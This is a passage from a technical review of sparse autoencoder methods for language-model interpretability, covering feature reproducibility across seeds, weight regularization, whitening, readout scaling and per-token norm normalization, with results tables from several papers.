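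Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features had good explanations, so they were not simply failed features.

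How much the learned features vary between seeds depends on the sparsity balance. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds for each $k$. The share of features with a match in both other runs was 64.2% at $k = 64$, 55.7% at $k = 128$ and 3.4% at $k = 256$. Inactive features explain part of the drop, but only about 16% of the features still in use at $k = 256$ had matches.

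In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a weaker version of the same trend in GPT-2. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
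| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |

More training helps, but not indefinitely: about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Agreement between seeds rises as L0 falls in these experiments, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that mixing gets worse as L0 falls below the true value. The models and layers differ, but together the results suggest that a feature can be reproducible and still wrong. This would happen if correlation pushed every run towards the same mixture.

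The usual threshold for a match, a cosine of 0.7 (an angle of about 46°), is also loose enough to miss much of the mixing. In the two-feature example, the tilted direction has a cosine of 0.85 with $d_1$ and even the equal mixture has a cosine of 0.707, so both would count as matches for $d_1$. Two SAEs with different penalties could therefore appear to share nearly all their features even if one mixed correlated concepts throughout.

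### Subspaces that reproduce better than features

Counting unmatched features can also exaggerate the difference between two SAEs. If several features lie in a shared plane, one run may learn one set of directions in that plane and another run a rotated set. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this in 96 SAEs. The decoder directions of unstable features had an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions they fill) of 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with 80–81% for stable features. The main directions of one run's unstable features also captured the unstable features of other runs well.

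They then built synthetic data with 80 ordinary features and 20 features confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run, but a feature learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The subspaces these features spanned were still more similar between runs than chance would predict.

This makes rotation within a shared subspace a plausible cause of seed dependence, though Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains every unstable feature. The subspaces in GPT-2 are also large. Two random subspaces that each contain 60% of the dimensions capture 60% of each other's variance on average, so high overlap is partly expected by chance. A comparison of normalizations would need the overlap between seeds as a baseline for subspaces as well as for single features.

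### Penalties on the weights

If features vary between seeds because the objective leaves them underdetermined, an additional penalty might settle them. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add an L2 penalty on the SAE's weights:

$$\lambda_w \left( \lVert W_{enc} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_{dec} \rVert^2 \right)$$

The effect of this penalty depends on how the decoder is normalized. If every decoder direction has norm one, $\lVert W_{dec} \rVert^2$ equals the number of features, so the penalty acts only on the encoder. If the norms are free, it also penalizes long decoder directions, which closes the decoder-norm loophole. The strength of the penalty also depends on the scale of the activations. Scaling them by α multiplies the squared error by α² but leaves the best unpenalized encoder weights unchanged, so the effective coefficient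 becomes $\lambda_w/\alpha^2$.

Jedryszek and Crook first trained SAEs with an L1 activation penalty on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They compared SAEs that had free decoder norms and separately initialized encoders against SAEs that had norm-one decoders and tied initialization, in which each encoder vector starts as a copy of its decoder direction. The last column below uses Paulo and Belrose's criterion and counts only alive features, those whose encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

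| Decoder norms and initialization | L2 penalty | Decoder cosine above 0.7 | Shared in encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, untied | No | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Free, untied | Yes | 7.4% | 2.9% |
| Norm one, tied | No | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| Norm one, tied | Yes | 42.9% | 22.5% |

The largest increase in decoder agreement, from 3.6% to 48.3%, came without any weight penalty. Conventions for norms and initialization can therefore greatly affect agreement between seeds, but the experiment changed both at once, so it cannot separate their effects. With norm-one decoders, adding the L2 penalty raised only the stricter measure, which also requires the encoders to agree. This fits with the penalty acting only on the encoder.

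On Pythia-70M, with TopK SAEs, norm-one decoders and tied initialization, the L2 penalty raised the shared fraction of alive features from under 2% to about 35%. But at $k = 40$ it also reduced the number of alive features from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features rose only from fewer than 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train an unpenalized SAE with about 1,700 features to check. Their suspicion is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller SAEs agree more between seeds.

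The steering results need a similar correction. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 alive features from each SAE and added five units of each feature's direction to the residual stream while the model generated text. A language model then judged whether the text had moved towards the concept in the feature's explanation. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0% with the L2 penalty, but 115 of the 300 features from the penalized SAE had no valid explanation and were never steered. Counting them as failures would lower its success rate to 8.0%. The improvement is real for a user who picks features that have explanations, but it is weak evidence that the penalty makes a typical feature easier to steer with.

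### Which effects exceed seed variation

The clearest effect on feature directions in a language model comes from an experiment in which L0 barely changed. Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty with coefficient β to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, with five seeds at each of four strengths. Raising β from 0 to 0.3 lowered L0 from 64.00 to 63.47 and changed the error outside the dominant direction by less than 1%. But the number of features partly aligned with the dominant direction rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, out of 3,072. Among the 50 features whose removal most worsened the model's predictions, the share with a match in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%.

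This change is far larger than the variation between seeds, and neither L0 nor reconstruction error reflects it. Activation scale could produce part of it, since multiplying the activations by ten at β = 0.3 has the same effect on the best dictionary as lowering β to 0.03, another strength in the experiment.

Details of decoder normalization can also affect reconstruction by much more than seed noise. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* compares groups of 13 runs that differ in one setting, using TopK SAEs with an L2 penalty on the feature activations. Starting the decoder directions at norm 0.1 instead of 1 changed explained variance by about 0.02, which is 23 times the standard deviation between seeds. Removing the part of each decoder gradient that would only change the direction's length changed explained variance by 14 standard deviations, but had no detectable effect without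 the penalty. The paper did not compare the learned directions.

There is strong evidence from synthetic data, where the true features are known, that a wrong L0 changes the features themselves. In language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that cosines and probing performance change with L0 across three seeds, but they do not match features to test whether they differ more between L0 values than between seeds.

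That comparison requires some care when the SAEs share a seed, because some of their agreement may come from starting at the same point. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) trained SAEs on language models before and after removing some of the models' weights, and matched 50–80% of the features when the pruning was light. Only 2.8% matched between different seeds, but the SAEs before and after pruning had the same seed, which may make the effect of pruning look smaller than it is. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about *Gemma Scope*, whose SAEs all started from one seed.

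A fair test of dataset scaling would train SAEs with several seeds at each scale and compare only SAEs with different seeds, both within a scale and between scales. It would do this once with λ fixed and once with λ retuned to the same L0. If the units view is right, then after retuning, SAEs from different scales should agree as much as SAEs from the same scale. None of these experiments makes that comparison, so we still don't know whether the roughly ninefold growth of norms in Llama 3.1 8B, left uncorrected, would change an SAE's features more than a new seed does.

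## Whether every direction in the activations should count equally

Scaling each layer by one constant can offset the growth of norms with depth, but it doesn't change the relative scale of directions within a layer, which can differ much more than norms do between layers. An SAE trained on squared error mostly learns to reconstruct the directions along which the activations vary most, so some researchers rescale the directions before training to give the others more weight.

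The squared error of a reconstruction is the sum of the squared errors along any complete set of perpendicular directions. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another. Explaining another 1% of a direction's variance lowers the loss by 1 for the strong direction and by 0.01 for the weak one. A dictionary with a limited number of features therefore reduces the loss most by using them to reconstruct the strong direction.

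Delisle and Tan found that, on tokens with exceptionally large activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in their TopK SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction. A single feature pointing along that direction could have reconstructed it.

### Standardization and whitening

Standardizing each coordinate separately works well against massive activations, which occur in a few coordinates. But it ignores correlations, so it can leave in place a strong direction that is spread over many coordinates.

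Whitening also removes the correlations. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation and $\Sigma = E D E^\top$ the covariance matrix, where the columns of $E$ are the principal components (uncorrelated directions at right angles) and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds their variances. The whitened activation is

$$z = D^{-1/2} E^\top (x - \mu)$$

The formula first rotates the activations so that the principal components become the coordinate axes, then standardizes each coordinate. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) follows these two steps. A variant called ZCA whitening then rotates the result back, using $\Sigma^{-1/2} = E D^{-1/2} E^\top$. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) prefers ZCA because it changes the vectors less than any other whitening transformation.

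As *Neural Multivariate Regression* (2025) points out, whitened data stays white when rotated. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so the best SAE is the same for every rotated version. Training runs can still differ, because the Adam optimizer adjusts its steps separately for each coordinate.

Suppose two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8 and each has a standard deviation of 1, so standardization changes nothing. The variance is 1.8 along the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, where both coordinates rise together, and 0.2 along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, where one rises as the other falls. Before whitening, an error of length 0.3 along either direction adds 0.09 to the squared error. After whitening, the same error adds 0.09/1.8 = 0.05 along the first direction and 0.09/0.2 = 0.45 along the second, nine times as much.

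Whether this helps depends on where the correlation came from, and the covariance matrix doesn't contain that information. At least two kinds of data would produce the matrix in the example:

- Two uncorrelated concepts whose directions are only 37° apart (a cosine of 0.8). Whitening puts the directions at right angles, so that a dot product with one direction no longer picks up the other concept.
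- Two concepts that tend to occur together, with directions at right angles. Whitening pushes the directions to a cosine of −0.8 and creates interference that the original activations did not have.

An SAE's encoder vectors need not equal its decoder directions, so the encoder can learn to compensate for such interference, but it then has more to learn during training.

### Whitening before training

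Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, brought whitening from classical sparse coding to SAEs for language models. They motivated it with a simulation that mixed two sparse sources into two-dimensional data. They scored about a million candidate dictionaries, covering all pairs of angles, for sparsity and for closeness to the true dictionary. The sparsest dictionaries were the closest to the true one only after whitening.

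The correlation in this simulation comes from the mixing, as it did for the uncorrelated concepts 37° apart. The simulation also has only as many features as dimensions. An SAE has many more features than dimensions, so whitening cannot put them all at right angles.

Their main experiment used layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each layer, they trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, using three penalty coefficients for ReLU SAEs and two values of $k$ for TopK SAEs. This gave 12 ReLU settings and 8 TopK settings, and they trained each with and without whitening.

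Their objective gives the encoder whitened activations and applies the sparsity penalty to whitened coordinates. Unlike full whitening, it converts the reconstruction back to the original coordinates before measuring the error, so strong directions still dominate the error, just as they do without whitening.

What does change is the price of each feature. Consider a feature of length $a$ along a principal component with standard deviation $s$, and suppose its decoder direction has norm one in the whitened coordinates. A feature activation of $f$ then adds a vector of length $sf$ in the original units, and the loss is

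$$(a - sf)^2 + \lambda f$$

The feature is worth including only if $a$ exceeds $\lambda/(2s)$. The table compares this threshold with those of the plain and the fully whitened objectives at λ = 1.

| Error measured in | Penalty measured in | Threshold | Strong direction, $s = 2$ | Weak direction, $s = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | Original coordinates | $\lambda/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
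| Whitened coordinates | Whitened coordinates | $\lambda s/2$ | 1 | 0.25 |
| Original coordinates | Whitened coordinates | $\lambda/(2s)$ | 0.25 | 1 |

Full whitening makes the objective favor features in weak directions more, but under these assumptions, Sarawatula and Klindt's objective for ReLU SAEs favors them less. They describe their method as giving equal importance to all directions, which is true of the encoder's input but not of the loss. If the method brings out weak directions in ReLU SAEs, this is more likely because equal variances make training easier, which is their other explanation. With TopK, by contrast, whitening ranks a contribution of a given length higher when it lies in a weak direction.

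The next table gives their results. The preserved predictions score is 1 when the language model predicts the next token as well from the reconstruction as from the real activation. Single-feature probing is the accuracy of probes that use only one feature. The last two rows measure disentanglement. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as texts in which every doctor is male, and measures how much removing the features tied to gender reduces the bias. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features tied to one class and tests whether this mainly harms the classifier for that class.

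| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Preserved predictions | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Single-feature probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

For TopK SAEs, the changes in SCR and TPP were not statistically significant. All the other changes in the table were.

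### Was sparsity matched?

In the TopK runs, the whitened and unwhitened SAEs had the same $k$. In the ReLU runs, Sarawatula and Klindt used the same three values of λ (0.012, 0.02 and 0.06) with and without whitening, and they report no L0. As the thresholds above show, the same λ is a different penalty after whitening. If the activations had a mean squared norm of one, as in *SAEBench*, the threshold for a direction of average variance would have risen 28-fold in Pythia-160M and 48-fold in Gemma 2 2B. With larger activations, it would have risen less or fallen. The ReLU comparison therefore mixes the effect of whitening with a change of unknown size in the effective penalty.

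The TopK results help separate the effect of whitening from that of a change in L0, because TopK fixes L0. Probing scores rose by 0.055 in the TopK runs and by 0.054 in the ReLU runs, so a change in L0 isn't needed to explain the gain. Explained variance also fell by nearly the same amount in both. Disentanglement scores rose only in the ReLU runs, where L0 could change, so a change in L0 could account for much of that rise. Even after whitening, the ReLU runs had lower disentanglement scores than the unwhitened TopK SAEs.

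The disentanglement scores, SCR and TPP, may also be poor measures of disentanglement. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) found that TPP clearly separates TopK and JumpReLU SAEs from standard ones and rises on average during training. But when Chanin audited both scores on synthetic data with known features, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs, and TPP at its usual setting did not correlate with how well the learned directions matched the true ones. On Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell during training when more features than usual were removed. Chanin advises against using either score.

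The evidence for the probing gain is stronger. Chanin puts the smallest reliable difference between two single evaluations at 0.035, and the gains here exceed that even though they are averages over 12 and 8 pairs. That threshold accounts for noise in the evaluation but not for variation between training seeds. Still, a gain of the same size in two designs is unlikely to be due to chance. The loss in explained variance is a weak argument against the gain, because in *SynthSAEBench* the design with the best probing scores and the best match to the true directions also had poor explained variance.

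### Whitening everything or removing one direction

Delisle and Tan tested full whitening on TopK SAEs with 64 active features, so sparsity was matched. They compared it with a simpler remedy they call bypass, which removes the dominant direction from the activations, trains the SAE on the rest, and adds the direction back to the reconstruction. In the table, bypass has 63 active features plus one number for the removed direction. The error is the unexplained share of the variance outside the dominant direction, and the prediction loss is the language model's loss when it runs on the reconstruction (lower is better).

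| Model | Error, standard | Error, whitened | Error, bypass | Prediction loss, standard | Prediction loss, whitened | Prediction loss, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.7% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 4.114 | 4.136 | 4.116 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.1% | 21.8% | 21.9% | 3.196 | 3.202 | 3.184 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.3% | 19.6% | 20.2% | 2.505 | 2.465 | 2.465 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19.8% | 20.0% | 19.5% | 3.042 | 3.041 | 3.036 |

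Whitening made a large difference only in Qwen, where bypass did almost as well. The whitening formula explains why the two results are so close. To avoid dividing by tiny numbers, it adds a constant to every variance, equal to one ten-thousandth of the largest variance. Qwen's dominant direction is so strong that this constant is roughly 300 times the average variance of the other directions. Most of those directions are therefore divided by nearly the same number, and whitening mainly shrinks the dominant direction, which makes it close to a soft form of bypass.

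Whitening also raised the total error in Qwen to 2.4 times its standard value, because the whitened SAE reconstructed the dominant direction less accurately. Bypass avoids this increase, so treating the direction separately looks like the better choice when the problem is a single direction.

### Scaling by a model's output matrix

The last step of a language model multiplies the final activation by an output matrix, called the readout, to give every possible next token a score, called a logit. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) used the readout to study the choice of coordinates. The readout can be broken down into directions at right angles, and it multiplies the activation along each direction by a separate factor, called a gain. If two directions have gains of 100 and 1, equal activation errors along them contribute to the squared logit error in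 the ratio 10,000 to 1. An SAE trained on logits therefore concentrates on the high-gain direction.

Xiao and Wilson can also divide the gains back out. The scaled and gain-free coordinates contain the same information because each can be computed from the other, so any difference between SAEs trained on them comes from the coordinates and the training procedure.

Their main experiment used synthetic data with 16 known factors in eight dimensions, two of them active in each example. The condition number, the ratio of the largest gain to the smallest, was always 100. They varied whether the factors were random directions in the gain-free coordinates or in the scaled ones. They measured recovery as the average cosine between the learned directions and the true factors after the best one-to-one matching.

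| Factors generated in | SAE trained on gain-free coordinates | SAE trained on scaled coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-free coordinates | 0.836 | 0.503 |
| Scaled coordinates | 0.482 | 0.836 |

The two scores of 0.836 are equal by construction, because the SAE receives the same inputs in both cases. The finding is the drop to about 0.5 in the other cases. By a rough calculation, 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score about the same after matching, so an SAE trained in the wrong coordinates recovered little or nothing.

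No coordinate system can be best for all data, even when the readout is known exactly. Removing the gains raised recovery from 0.503 to 0.836 for one kind of data and lowered it from 0.836 to 0.482 for the other. The condition number was the same in all four cases, so a researcher can't use it to choose coordinates. It affects only how much recovery the wrong choice loses. In a separate series with factors generated in gain-free coordinates, recovery by the SAE trained on scaled coordinates fell from 0.913 at a condition number of 1 to 0.744 at 10 and 0.506 at 100.

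### How much of the effect comes from the loss

The obvious explanation for the drop seems to be that errors are weighted differently. Xiao and Wilson tested this by keeping the scaled inputs and undoing the gains only in the loss. With factors generated in gain-free coordinates, this raised recovery from 0.484 to 0.628, about 43% of the way to the 0.818 reached by an SAE trained entirely in gain-free coordinates.

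The rest of the gap comes from the encoder. It still received inputs in which some directions were 100 times as large as others, and its training steps did not adjust for the difference. When Xiao and Wilson also undid the scaling at the encoder's input and restored it after the decoder, the result matched gain-free training in every trial.

The size of the gap also depends on the optimizer's settings and the training procedure. With a different, untuned training procedure, the gap was 0.166 instead of 0.334.

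Sarawatula and Klindt changed the encoder's input but not the weighting of errors, the reverse of the loss-only test. Xiao and Wilson's experiment makes it plausible that such a change can alter the features by itself, but it doesn't show that the change improves them in a language model, where nobody knows which coordinates the features were "generated" in.

### The trade-off in language models

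For language models, Xiao and Wilson could only measure reconstruction and usefulness. They trained TopK SAEs on the final activations of three small models, using three text datasets and two values of $k$, for 18 settings in total. They scored every SAE in both coordinate systems. SAEs trained on gain-free coordinates explained more of the gain-free variance in all 18 settings, and SAEs trained on logits explained more of the logit variance in 17.

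| Model | Condition number | Gain-free training: change in gain-free explained variance | Gain-free training: change in logit explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.4 | +0.009 | −0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 22.6 | +0.022 | −0.006 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 79.4 | +0.057 | −0.027 |

Each SAE is better at what it was trained to do, and the differences are larger in models with more unequal gains, though three models are too few to establish a trend. Neither score is neutral. Logit error sensibly weights each direction according to its effect on the model's output, while gain-free error measures how faithfully the SAE reproduces the activation itself.

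Little changes for someone who trains SAEs on activations in the usual way. In these models the gain-free coordinates are a rotation of the final activation, so an ordinary SAE already works without the gains. Its gain-free explained variance was within 0.013 of that of the SAEs trained on the rotated activations.

Training time also matters. In a separate experiment, Xiao and Wilson reduced Qwen2.5's readout to six emotion labels. Gain-free training led by 0.0198 in logit explained variance after 60 passes through the data, but by only 0.0016 after 1,000 passes, when both SAEs were above 0.96. The six-label readout has nearly equal gains, with a condition number of 1.4, so there was little to correct, and the early lead came mostly from learning faster. They did not extend training in the same way on the full readouts, where the gains differ far more.

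### Are the weak directions noise?

The usual objection to whitening is that a direction with little variance may contain only noise. Whitening scales signal and noise along a direction by the same factor, so it doesn't make any single direction noisier. But it gives a direction that is all noise the same weight as one that is all signal, and the SAE may then use features to represent the noise. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest this as a possible explanation for the worse reconstruction.

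The loss in preserved predictions seems larger than the drops of 2.6% and 2.3% they report. With whitening, the share of predictive performance that the SAE fails to preserve more than doubled for ReLU SAEs, from 2.0% to 4.6%, and roughly tripled for TopK SAEs at the same $k$, from 1.0% to 3.2%. The whitened TopK SAEs used their active features to capture information that mattered less to the model's predictions than the information they lost.

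Variance may be a poor guide to importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify its inputs by two properties, one easy to compute and one hard. The network learned both perfectly and used both in the same way at its output, yet the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output and the hard one for only about 5%. Part of the reason is that the network learned the easy property first. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained it on the hard property first. The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), also confirmed that these representations causally affect the network's outputs.

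This is good evidence that squared error can neglect directions a network relies on. It is weaker support for whitening, which boosts every weak direction, useful or not. A property with 5% of the variance is also large compared with the weakest directions in a language model, thousands of which may together account for less than 1%.

Xiao and Wilson found that fully whitening the activations can make an SAE's features much worse at detecting labels. They measured this by the AUROC of the best single feature, where 0.5 is chance. On news topics, with 32 active features, ordinary SAEs scored between 0.78 and 0.83 across the three models, while whitened ones scored between 0.52 and 0.53. In Qwen2.5, even an untrained SAE on ordinary activations scored 0.65.

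This seems to contradict Sarawatula and Klindt's probing gain, but the two experiments differ in at least two important ways. Xiao and Wilson measured the error in whitened coordinates, so the weak directions actually counted equally. They also estimated the covariance from only 2,400 texts. For Qwen2.5, with 896 coordinates, a standard result on random matrices implies that the most underestimated direction would have an estimated variance of about 15% of the true value, even if the activations were independent and normally distributed. Whitening would then inflate that direction's variance more than sixfold on new texts. Sarawatula and Klindt used 32,768 activations for Gemma's 2,304 coordinates, which gives 54% instead of 15%.

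A floor on the variances, like Delisle and Tan's, limits how much whitening amplifies the weakest directions, because directions far below the floor keep their relative sizes. But only directions well above the floor are treated equally, so the result depends on where it is set. Delisle and Tan set it at a ten-thousandth of the largest variance, and Xiao and Wilson at a millionth. In a model with one dominant direction, the largest variance is a poor guide to the ordinary ones, so the same fraction can mean nearly full whitening in one layer and hardly any in another.

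### Choosing coordinates from the data

Other properties of the data might identify the right coordinates even though the covariance matrix alone can't. In the two-dimensional example, each activation containing a single concept lies along one of two lines, and the angle between those lines differs between the two cases.

Xiao and Wilson built a predictor on a similar idea. Its inputs are the typical overlap between the directions of the training examples, the spread of variances in each coordinate system, and the planned sparsity. It has no access to the true factors. They fixed the formula and made forecasts for 36 new pairs of synthetic runs before training the SAEs. For every pair, the predictor correctly forecast which coordinates would better identify the active factors. Full whitening, which the predictor did not consider, beat gain-free training in 34 of the 36 pairs, so it can do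 very well on data that suits it.

For language models, they fitted a similar predictor to forecast which coordinates would give better label detection. On two held-out models, its average error was 0.017, compared with 0.009 for assuming no difference. In all four settings where the difference exceeded 0.01, its prediction of the better coordinates was wrong.

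## Whether a token's norm should decide which features are active

Whitening and dataset scaling each apply the same transformation to every token, so tokens can still differ greatly in norm. For example, if two activations have norms of 50 and 100, dividing every activation in the layer by 50 gives them norms of 1 and 2, while per-token normalization gives both a norm of 1.

The choice matters because an SAE's encoder scores each feature by an inner product:

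$$w_i \cdot x = \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert \cos(w_i, x)$$

Here $w_i$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$. Doubling the norm of an activation doubles this score for every feature, although the direction has not changed. Most transformers, however, remove the norm before each sublayer (the attention or feed-forward part of a layer) uses the activation. Many recent models do this with RMSNorm, which computes

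$$\sqrt{n}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert} \odot g$$

where $n$ is the number of coordinates and $g$ holds one learned multiplier for each. Two activations with the same direction and different norms therefore give the next sublayer the same input.

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, tested how much the norm of an activation affects the output of Qwen3-8B. They took 500 random pairs of tokens at each of three layers and swapped either the directions or the norms of their activations. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 87 to 2,560 times as much as swapping norms. That comparison is uneven, because a new direction replaces everything the activation represents, while two random tokens often have similar norms. They also multiplied norms by factors between 0.5 and 5, and compared the effect with that of a random direction. The random direction had only 2.2 times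 as much effect as changing the norm at layer 9, 3.5 times at layer 18 and 11.6 times at layer 27.

The norm can still matter because later layers add their outputs to the unnormalized stream. An output of norm 50, at right angles to the stream, turns an activation of norm 100 by 27° but one of norm 200 by only 14°.

### Normalizing each token before training

Gao and colleagues remove the norm from the SAE's input altogether. If $m$ is the mean of an activation's own coordinates, the encoder receives

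$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x - m}{\lVert x - m \rVert}$$

The loss measures the error in reconstructing $\tilde{x}$. An activation with a large norm therefore does not raise the features' scores or count for more in the loss. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) applies nearly the same steps to models that control robots.

An SAE trained this way cannot restore the original activation on its own. Putting a reconstruction back into the language model requires saving each token's mean and norm and using them to undo the normalization. Gerasimov and colleagues instead normalize with the mean and standard deviation of a whole sample of activations, and fold both into the SAE's weights after training. This is impossible with a per-token norm, which differs from token to token.

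Delisle and Tan included this kind of normalization in their comparison of whitening and bypass, and undid it before measuring the results. The error is again the unexplained share of the variance outside the dominant direction.

| Model | Error, standard | Error, per-token | Prediction loss, standard | Prediction loss, per-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.7% | 13.8% | 4.114 | 4.129 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.1% | 22.2% | 3.196 | 3.201 |
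| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.3% | 47.4% | 2.505 | 2.656 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 3.042 | 3.038 |

Only Qwen changed much, and it got worse. A likely reason is that restoring the norm magnifies errors on very long activations. If an activation is 100 times as long as usual, a relative error of 1%, which is negligible in the normalized loss, becomes as long as an ordinary activation.

### A score with a learned dependence on the norm

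Naihin and Stambler leave the reconstruction target and the loss at full scale and change only the encoder's score:

$$s_i(x) = e^b \lVert x_c \rVert^a \cos(x_c, w_i) + b_{enc,i}$$

Here $x_c$ is the activation minus the decoder offset, and $a$ and $b$ are learned parameters. With $a = 0$, the score depends only on direction, apart from the offset. With $a = 1$, the score is the inner product of $x_c$ with a unit-norm encoder vector, up to a constant factor. In a second version, each feature has its own exponent, equal to a shared value plus a learned difference.

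The experiments used BatchTopK SAEs trained on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 500 million tokens, 65,536 features and an average of 80 active features per token. The table gives averages over three seeds, except the third row, which comes from one. Single-feature probing accuracy is averaged over eight datasets.

| Measure | Standard | One exponent | Exponent per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
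| Single-feature probing | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Explained variance, highest-norm quarter of tokens | −184 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Learned exponent | – | 0.258 | 0.076 on average |

The probing gain is more than ten times the standard deviation between seeds. Much of it comes from two datasets. The per-feature version raised accuracy from 0.644 to 0.992 on recognizing natural languages and from 0.515 to 0.813 on recognizing programming languages. Without those two datasets, the gain is still 0.091.

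With an exponent of 0.258, making an activation 50 times as long multiplies the cosine part of the score by only 2.7. Naihin and Stambler take the low exponents as evidence that training favors direction over norm. But $a$ starts at zero, and they leave testing other starting values to future work. At layer 27, the average per-feature exponent also kept growing during training, from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.113 after 50 million and 0.362 after 500 million. No feature's exponent exceeded 0.5, but the low values may partly reflect the starting value and the length of training.

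Dataset scaling is still a change of units for this score. Multiplying every activation by α multiplies the cosine part by $\alpha^a$, and adding $(1-a)\log\alpha$ to $b$ brings the total factor to α. The scale does affect training, because $e^b$ starts at $\sqrt{n}$, which is 64 for a model with 4,096 coordinates. At layer 8 of Mistral-7B, where the typical norm is 6.3, that starting value was ten times too large and every feature died. Anthropic's rule of scaling the mean norm to $\sqrt{n}$ would have prevented the mismatch.

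### Features that are active mainly on long activations

To find out where the probing gain came from, Naihin and Stambler matched features between the standard SAE and the per-feature cosine SAE. Two features matched if their activations across tokens had a correlation of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions had a cosine above 0.7. Of the standard SAE's 64,450 features in use, 55,789 had no match. These unmatched features fired 22 times as often on the highest-norm quarter of tokens as on the lowest, compared with 4.7 times for the unmatched cosine features.

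They then restricted the probes to matched features, and the gap between the SAEs shrank from 0.149 to 0.020. They conclude that about 87% of the gain comes from features that the standard SAE never learns, because norm-detecting features have taken their places.

The matching test may exaggerate how different the dictionaries are, because a few enormous values can dominate a correlation. Two features with the same direction could behave alike on ordinary tokens and still fail the test. When the researchers compared decoder directions alone, 31% of a sample of 1,000 features had a match, rather than 13%. Seed variation would also probably leave many features without a match even if both SAEs used the same score, given how few features Paulo and Belrose could match between seeds.

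A second experiment in the paper is hard to reconcile with the 87% figure. Naihin and Stambler trained a standard SAE and a cosine SAE on 50 million tokens, then swapped their scores without changing any weights. The cosine score raised the standard SAE's probing accuracy from 0.694 to 0.763, almost exactly the cosine SAE's 0.766. The standard score lowered the cosine SAE's accuracy to 0.698. The standard SAE must therefore have already contained most of the directions that the probes needed. Swapping the score is not a usable repair, however, because it cut the standard SAE's explained variance from 0.709 to 0.599.

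The unmatched features are not obviously useless, either. A language model described 1,000 features per SAE and tried to predict from each description where the feature would be active. It succeeded for 20.1% of the standard features, 21.3% of those with one shared exponent and 19.2% of those with separate exponents. The rate for standard features would probably be lower if most of them detected only norm. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) give another reason for caution in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They studied features that are active on a large share of tokens and found that some track a token's position and others reconstruct a leading principal component. When they removed the subspace of these features from the activations and retrained, fewer such features appeared, so the features seem to arise from the activations themselves.

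### Why reweighting the loss barely helped

A high-norm activation raises the feature scores in a standard SAE. It also produces larger training steps, because the gradient of an inner product with respect to the encoder vector is the activation itself. The median feature's encoder gradients were 1.6 to 2.0 times as large on the highest-norm quarter of tokens as on the lowest. With the cosine score, the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.0.

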